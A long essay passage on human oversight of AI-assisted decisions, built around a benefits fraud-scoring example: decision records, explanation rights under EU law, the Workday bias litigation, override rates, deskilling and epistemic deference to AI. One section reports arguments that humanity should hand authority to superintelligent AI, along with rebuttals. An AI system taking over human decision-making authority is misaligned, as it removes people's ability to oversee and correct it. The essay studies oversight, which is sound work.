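Waiting for better tests can also do harm. If caseworkers suspend 25% of honest claimants and the model's advice would reduce this to 10%, delaying the advice for a year to perfect the evaluation would leave many more honest people suspended. But the agency can know that the advice would help only if it has measured how accurately its caseworkers decide the same claims without it.

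## What records are needed to explain and challenge a decision?

Tests done in advance can show how often a model is wrong, but a claimant whose payments have stopped needs to know what happened to his own claim. If his letter reads only, "We have suspended your payments while we check your claim," he cannot tell that the agency used a fraud score.

To challenge the decision, he has to find out whether the caseworker saw AI advice, what produced that advice, and what she added. His grounds for a challenge depend on the answers. If the agency's data lists three moves when he made only one, he can have the error corrected. If the data is accurate but the model treats moving as a sign of fraud, he can dispute the model. If his tenancy agreements were already in the file, he can ask why the caseworker disregarded them.

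Many people never learn that AI was involved. There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, and experts cited by Boursorama think one reason may be that applicants don't know employers use them.

### A minimum record

The table lists what the agency would need to keep for each decision.

| Item | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the score, and which threshold applied | Whether the system was suitable |
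| Input | What the model had to work with | Whether the data was correct |
| Output as displayed | What the caseworker saw, including the wording of the prompt | Whether she understood it |
| Her view before the advice, if the agency asks for one | Whether she changed her mind after seeing the score | Whether she formed her first view carefully |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether she could have read the file | Whether she did |
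| Reasons | What she can be asked to defend | Whether these were her real reasons |
| Final action and any override | Whether she followed the advice, and who approved a refusal | Whether she was right |

The agency has to save the input and output at the time of the decision, because it may not be able to recreate them later. The claimant's data may have changed, and a language model can give a different answer to the same question. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the thresholds and any documents the system retrieved. If the vendor has since updated the model, it may be impossible to establish which version produced the disputed result.

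Suppose the agency logs only the score and the decision, and two entries both read "Score 0.82. Suspension approved." The first caseworker noted before seeing the score that the three moves needed explaining, then spent seven minutes on the file and found nothing that accounted for them. The second approved the suspension after six seconds without opening the file, which contained the tenancy agreements. The first may have made a reasonable mistake, while the second exercised no judgement. An agency could present 10,000 such entries as proof that a person had reviewed every claim.

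Even a detailed record can mislead readers about how a caseworker reached a decision. She may leave a file open while she does something else, so that the log overstates how long she spent reading it, or she may pick the same reason from a menu every time. If a language model drafts her reasons, good writing is little evidence of what she thought, so the record should show that the model drafted them and what she changed. Her reasons are more convincing when they mention something in the file that was not on the screen showing the AI's score.

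### The right to an explanation

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

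In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" matters because the description CK received did not match the result. A general account of how a scoring system works would not be enough if the company had not followed it in her case.

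The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation. It suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

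In the benefits case, the agency could write: "Your score was 0.82. With one change of address instead of three, it would have been 0.55, and our system would not have recommended suspension." The claimant would then know to send his tenancy agreements. But the agency chooses which change to describe, and an accurate letter could mention only the address changes and omit the effect of his nationality. A regulator with access to the model could test the other factors.

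The expert had also proposed giving CK a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether hers was consistent. Such a list could reveal other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company with such objections must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, which the CJEU said national law cannot do. By the time of this judgment, CK had been waiting more than five years since her first victory. An Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information, Rijo reports.

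This right to an explanation covers decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the caseworker's review was meaningful, the agency may not have to give the claimant an explanation, although he can still ask for his personal data, including his score. He could argue, following SCHUFA, that she relied on the score so heavily that the score itself counts as the automated decision. But to prove this he would need records of how she and her colleagues usually decide, and the agency holds those records.

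### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it applies even if a caseworker exercised real judgement. A person affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may restrict this right.

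Two other articles would supply some of the evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and to tell people when such a system is used to make or assist decisions about them. For a benefits system, neither article requires a record of the caseworker's reasons or of what she thought before she saw the score. Six months may also be too short. Frances Walter, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home after the period estimated by an algorithm ended, waited more than a year for a judge to rule in her favour.

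The postponement to 2 December 2027 described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) covers Articles 12 and 26. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the EU postponed only certain sections of the Act, not including Article 86, and kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. A claimant could therefore argue that he already has the right to an explanation. The agency could reply that this right applies only to high-risk systems, and that the EU also postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. If the claimant is correct, people can now demand explanations from agencies that the Act does not yet require to keep logs.

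### When the vendor and the employer each hold part of the evidence

Under Article 86, the deployer has to explain the decision. But Piernot and Jankov observe that the deployer often lacks the evidence to do so, because the software provider, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of it.

The applicants suing Workday over its recruiting software asked the company for its bias test results and for data about people who had applied for jobs with its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

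The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from its employer customers on demand. Workday's contract states that each customer owns its own content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). However, some of these employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

The bias tests were confidential for a different reason, attorney-client privilege. The privilege protected the data, code and results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Favro's *AI Governance* notes that the judge thought the tests had some value as evidence. Judge Rita Lin, who is in charge of the case, let the order stand on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

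A reasonable argument for this protection is that a company that had to hand over every unfavourable result might stop testing. But the law firm Houston Harbaugh now advises companies that want to keep such tests confidential to involve lawyers from the start. If many do, applicants will have less access to the best evidence of bias. However, a company that cites favourable results to defend itself in court risks having to disclose the data behind them.

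The plaintiffs obtained Workday's government filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The filings may help show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cannot show how the software treated people who applied to other employers.

The missing records now help Workday's defence. In November, the company argued that there is "no evidence" its AI features assessed most of the people who joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the disclosed data contained no ages. Workday also said applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments. But if applicants get the same outcomes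 either way, they cannot know whether the AI assessed them without the record.

Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday wants the court to break up the group and leave its members free to sue individually. If the court agrees, each person would have to obtain this evidence alone.

A benefits agency can avoid some problems in getting records from a vendor by writing access into its contract. The vendor could agree to keep a record of every model version, provide it on request and let the agency pass it to a regulator or court. Companies may prefer contracts that restrict access. Favro suggests that they use contracts to limit their control over other organisations' data, and so limit what a court can make them produce.

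### What override rates can reveal

An agency that keeps good records can also look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which staff reject the advice. The table shows four ways a caseworker might handle 100 claims that each score 0.82, 18 of them honest. In the harm column, a wrongful suspension again counts as three units and a missed fraud as one.

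| What the caseworker does | Overrides | Honest claimants spared | Frauds left in payment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Checks files well | 18 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| Overrides at random | 18 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Overrides whenever she has any doubt | 50 | 17 | 33 | 36 |

The second and third caseworkers have the same override rate, but one does almost four times as much harm as the other. Overriding at random is even worse than approving everything. A high override rate therefore does not prove good oversight, and an agency that set its staff a target of 18% could easily get random overrides. Oversight can also be good when the rate is low, because a very accurate model leaves little to correct.

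Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate alone. If overrides fall from 18% to 3% when the daily quota rises from 40 claims to 60, and the claims are similar, staff have probably stopped checking the AI's outputs.

### Appeals and planted cases

Successful appeals reveal mistakes that the agency would otherwise miss. But as with the nH Predict appeals, the success rate is a poor guide to how many unchallenged decisions were wrong. If 20 of 1,000 suspended claimants appeal and 16 win, the success rate is 80%, even if only 18% of all the suspensions were wrong. An agency that made appeals harder might have fewer reversals without making fewer mistakes.

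The reasons for reversals are more useful than the reversal rate. If most successful claimants relied on documents that were already in their files, caseworkers were not reading them. If most sent new documents, even a careful caseworker would have lacked the evidence, and the agency should have asked for it before stopping payments. To tell these cases apart, the agency needs a record of what was in each file at the time of the decision.

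The agency can also test caseworkers by mixing closed claims with known outcomes into their ordinary work and giving some of those claims wrong scores. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to pictures of real bags. Some of the test scores should be too low, some too high and some correct, since otherwise a caseworker could pass by rejecting every score. The agency must also make sure that the tests don't stop any real person's payments.

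Planted cases directly measure whether people notice errors during ordinary work, but they only test for errors the agency thought of. A small number of cases also gives only a rough estimate of how well one person detects errors. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 wrong scores, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If a whole office catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The method is therefore better for deciding whether an office has enough time and training than for ranking its staff.

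### Time, privacy and surveillance

A caseworker who handles 60 claims a day will spend an hour and a half writing if she takes 90 seconds on each to record her first view and her reasons. Unless the agency reduces her workload, she will have less time to read files, and her decisions could get worse. The agency could ask for written reasons only when the screen recommends suspension, whether or not she agrees. If that happens on 12 claims a day, the writing takes 18 minutes. Software can record the model version, input and output without taking any of her time.

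A saved input is another copy of someone's addresses, income and perhaps health problems, which staff could misuse or hackers could steal. Deleting it after a few weeks would protect that person's privacy but might destroy evidence they need for an appeal. A sensible compromise is to keep the full record until the appeal deadline passes or, if there is an appeal, until it ends, and to let only a few people open it. For long-term statistics, the agency can remove names and most personal details.

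Recording how long staff spend on each file also lets managers monitor them. A manager who sees that one caseworker takes 12 minutes while others take six may tell her to speed up, even though she may be the only one reading the files. Former naviHealth employees said managers there turned a predicted length of stay into a target. The agency could bar supervisors from using timing data in performance reviews and let investigators open an individual record only after a complaint or a serious error. Staff have more reason to record their doubts honestly if they know managers won't hold those doubts against them.

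### The power to contest

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight focuses too much on whether the professional exercises sound judgement. For Ji, the central question also includes whether the person affected still has room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. On this view, an agency could give its caseworkers ample time and authority and still treat a claimant badly if he had no way to respond to them.

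The argument is strong in the benefits case because the claimant knows why he moved and the caseworker does not. Suppose careful caseworkers can identify nine of the 18 honest claimants from their files. If the agency instead wrote to everyone before suspending payments, and 15 of the 18 sent their tenancy agreements, it would protect more people even with less careful staff. However, it would also keep paying fraudulent claims for a few more weeks.

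But the three who did not reply might be ill or unable to read the letter, and people who move often are especially likely to miss their post. Ji also stresses that disadvantaged people are the least able to cope with the consequences of a misguided decision. They may also be the least able to contest one. Some people, such as an unconscious patient or a man whom an army has selected as a target, have no chance to object at all, so the decider's judgement matters more for them than any right of appeal.

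A claimant may win his appeal without changing the model. Researchers on *recourse*, the ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, often ask what a person could change to get a different result. Ji objects that this accepts the system's categories as given. The claimant cannot undo his moves, and he should not have to stay in a bad flat to keep his score down. He may want to argue that moving should not count as a sign of fraud. That is hard to settle in one appeal, but a tenants' group could make the case if the agency published how many frequent movers it had suspended and how many of them proved honest.

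## What is left for the human decider when the AI knows more?

Good records can show that a caseworker really considered a claim, but not that this helped the claimant. If the fraud model is right much more often than she is, her own judgement may mostly add mistakes.

Suppose she judges 75% of claims correctly on her own, and her errors are independent of the model's. The table shows how often the model would be right when the two disagree.

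| Model's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|
| 85% | 65% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% |

If the model is 99% accurate and the human decider follows her own judgment whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in those cases 33 times for each time she is right. But if she always follows the model, the agency would get the same decisions without her. So she seems either to make the decisions worse or to have no effect on them.

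Deferring can still be a kind of decision. A patient who follows her doctor's advice has decided whom to trust, and so has the caseworker if she knows why the model deserves trust and would stop following it if those reasons no longer held. However, she decides only once to rely on the model, and does not separately decide each of the 60 cases she handles a day.

### Letting a better judgement replace one's own

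The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski applied a similar idea to belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the version for machines *AI preemptionism*. On this view, when an AI is a recognised authority on a question, its answer should replace the user's reasons rather than add to them. The main argument is that if the AI has a better track record than the user, she will be right most often by following it, and weighing its answer against her own view will sometimes lead her away from the truth.

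A caseworker who combines the AI's score with her own judgment can also count the claimant's three changes of address twice, because they have already helped to raise the score. A score of 0.82 means odds of about 4.6 to 1 that the claim is fraudulent. If she thinks frequent moves are three times as common among fraudulent claimants as among honest ones, and multiplies the odds by three, she gets 13.7 to 1, or a 93% probability of fraud, which is higher than the evidence justifies.

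If the model never processed the tenancy agreements, the human decider should weigh them separately, because the score covers only the evidence that went into it. If honest claimants are ten times as likely as fraudulent ones to have such agreements on file, the odds of fraud fall to 0.46 to 1, a probability of 31%, far below the agency's threshold of 75%.

Lange thinks AI makes this limit easy to forget, because people who have seen a system succeed assume that it has considered everything they know. He also worries that people may be unable to recognise a misleading authority if it never hesitates, and that a doctor who replaces her reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has nothing left to reason from. The output of current language models does include expressions of uncertainty and reasons, but this only partly addresses his worries, because the uncertainty can be badly calibrated and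 the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable, but to hold back in four situations.

| When to hold back | Example from the benefits agency | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable | The claimant is self-employed, and the developer tested the model only on employees | The caseworker, if the agency has told her about the tests |
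| Evidence points to bias or repeated errors | Scores are too high for people who move often | The agency, from many claims together |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A senior investigator thinks the claim is honest | The caseworker, if she has time to ask |
| The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider | The file contains tenancy agreements | The caseworker |

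In practice, this may differ little from a moderate preemptionism. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version that also lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Both approaches depend on how readily people use the exceptions. A caseworker can nearly always find something in a file that the model may have missed, so she also has to judge how strong that evidence is. To bring a score of 0.82 down to the threshold, she needs evidence that is about 1.5 times as likely if the claimant is honest as if the claimant is not. For a well-calibrated score of 0.99, the evidence must be 33 times as likely.

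Lange, like Rico Hauswald, thinks some AI systems could be authorities because they are in a better position to get the answer right. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini reply in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Reliability may be enough for someone who only wants the right answer, but it is less clearly enough for someone who must justify that answer to another person.

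### Advice that people can check

A decider gives up much less by using a better adviser if she can check the advice. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, such as the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. Researchers had sought for decades a method like theirs, which makes no random choices and takes a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

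This problem is an example of how checking can be easier than finding. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes a time when computer scientists could already check a proposed network this fast but had no equally fast way to find one by comparing costs without random choices. A network passes the check if each unused road costs at least as much as the most expensive road on the chosen route between the same two towns. For example, if three towns have possible roads costing 3, 4 and 6, a network that uses the roads costing 3 and 4 passes because the unused road costs 6.

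Khanna and his colleagues had to check that their algorithm works on every network, not just one. But a proof sets out its steps, and a competent reader can test whether each one follows. So they could vouch for the result for reasons they understood, even though the ideas were not theirs. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who use AI to enhance their own thinking remain fully responsible for mistakes in what they publish, though the AI's designers may sometimes share that responsibility.

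Software can do much of the checking too. In the proof-checking language Lean, mathematicians or AI systems write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a program can confirm every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it is the intended one. If its definition of a network excluded roads of equal cost, Lean would accept a valid proof of a narrower result than intended.

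Medical advice varies in how easily doctors can check it. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that an AI has marked on a mammogram. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why access to ordinary GPT-4 did not measurably help physicians. No trial has tested this, and a customised version of GPT-4 did help.

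### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a judge thinks a burglar should go to prison for two years, and an AI recommends four. The recommendation rests partly on a prediction about whether the longer sentence would prevent crime. Nobody can fully check that prediction for one man, because nobody will see what he would have done after the other sentence. The recommendation also rests on a view of what he deserves and how to weigh that against protecting other people, which no later event can prove right.

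The track-record argument therefore has little supporting evidence. Researchers could measure how often the AI's recommendations match the sentences past judges imposed, but this would count agreement with those judges' prejudices as accuracy.

The judge can still separate out the parts of the decision that evidence can test. Suppose the AI predicts that two extra years in prison would prevent one burglary for every five men who serve them, and studies of similar offenders support this. That works out to ten years of imprisonment for each burglary prevented, and the judge still has to decide whether that is justified.

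She also owes the burglar reasons. If she tells him that a usually reliable system recommended four years, she has explained why she trusted the system but not why he deserves the sentence, and his lawyer has nothing to dispute. The strongest reply to preemptionism is that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons, and must understand those reasons themselves. Sánchez describes a similar recommendation by Sokol that doctors should be able to justify following or rejecting AI advice on grounds other than that the system produced it.

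The duty is more demanding in court than in a clinic. A patient with an infection mainly wants to recover, so she might sensibly prefer a reliable diagnosis that nobody can explain. But if the possible treatments have different side effects, she needs reasons she can weigh against her own priorities. Even in science, where the aim is to get things right, results that nobody can fully trace do not fit the usual account of how researchers trust one another, according to Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*.

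### Losing the skill to object

Checking advice takes skill, which people may lose if the AI does most of the task. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a 2025 paper that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

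The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of it. The drop remained after they adjusted for other recorded factors, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. The study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes.

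Even if the AI caused the drop, it might still be worth using. In two randomised trials, similar systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A hospital that saw both those gains and the Polish loss would find more adenomas overall if it used the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. But its doctors would be less able to find adenomas on their own when the system failed.

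Lange expects his approach to preserve expertise, because deciders must keep looking for reasons to hold back. This seems optimistic if such reasons are rare, since a caseworker who finds one in only 1 of every 50 claims may stop looking. The agency could have staff decide some live claims without the score, but if they are right 75% of the time alone and 84% with it, they would make about 90 more wrong decisions per 1,000 such claims. Practising on closed claims would take staff time but wouldn't put any claimant's rent at risk.

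### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about deferring to systems far more capable than a fraud model. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) said some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. They extend the track-record argument, reasoning that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer.

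Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

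In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, saying that more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished governing society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug.

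Amodei's distinction between tasks and the use of public power is useful. Nearly everyone wants cars to avoid crashes, and accident records can show whether people or machines drive more safely. Governing involves choosing between aims that people disagree about. But the distinction does not settle who should make many ordinary decisions, such as suspending a benefit, which is both a task and a use of public power.

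The executives' stated positions are also closer than they appear from the argument. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei says much the same about governance. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without building different products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

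Formal control would not be enough if people no longer understood what they were controlling. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A caseworker who approves unexplained scores already faces this problem on a small scale.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also try to make models support people's judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética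 y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the person those assumptions and lets them make corrections.

This would help with advice that depends on values, because the user could see and change the weights. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

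A hard case could easily arise at the benefits agency if a caseworker with 60 claims to close asks a chatbot only for a verdict. Faithfulness to her intent, another of the five values, is a reason to give her one. Strengthening her ability to choose might be a reason to show her the tenancy agreements and let her decide. The claimant's ability to act for himself is also at stake, although he is not using the chatbot.

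### Choosing aims and acceptable errors

Even when an AI is more accurate, people still have to choose what it should be accurate about. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos describes spending several years on a tool to help doctors choose antidepressants for patients whose earlier drugs had failed. The tool did not make the doctors more accurate. The researchers eventually realised that it drew doctors' attention away from the patient, and that a patient's commitment to the treatment mattered more than a slightly better drug. They decided to design for a good conversation between doctor and patient instead.

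A badly chosen aim can also be unjust. Sánchez describes an algorithm that US health programmes used to select patients for extra care. It predicted spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less was spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, it selected too few of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, as its developers had trained it to, and doctors using it could not see the problem.

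Humans still have to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, but that role belongs mostly to institutions and developers. The caseworker did not decide that a wrongful suspension was three times as bad as a missed fraud. An AI could estimate how many honest people each threshold would harm, and could even recommend a ratio, but an agency that adopted the ratio would still have to defend it to the public.

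### Deciding when to use the AI

If the caseworker decides claim by claim whether to trust the model, she again has to tell good advice from bad. The agency can do better by using evidence from many cases to decide in advance which kinds of claim the model should handle. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have discovered these error rates by looking at one alert at a time.

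Sometimes the evidence supports leaving the human decider out. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A clinic that uses such a system openly may serve patients better than one that pays a specialist to approve every result unread. The case for leaving humans out of decisions to suspend benefits is much weaker, because someone can lose their home before a mistake is corrected.

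According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei would divide decisions about how much autonomy AI gets between governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the use. The people affected also need a part in these decisions, because a claimant cannot choose an agency that does not use AI scores, even if the caseworker may be free to ignore them.

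### Answering to the people affected

Suppose a caseworker follows a model that is right 99% of the time, but it gets one man's claim wrong. Her decision may have been reasonable, but he still needs someone who can listen to him and restore his payments. She can do this if she knows which facts the model used, what it may have missed, and how to reopen the claim. If she can only repeat the model's score, the agency is using her to take complaints she can't resolve.

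The person deciding a claim can't answer every question about it, however well she understands it. She needs to answer if the claimant asks why nobody considered his tenancy agreements, but the official who approved the model needs to explain why moving house counts as a sign of fraud.
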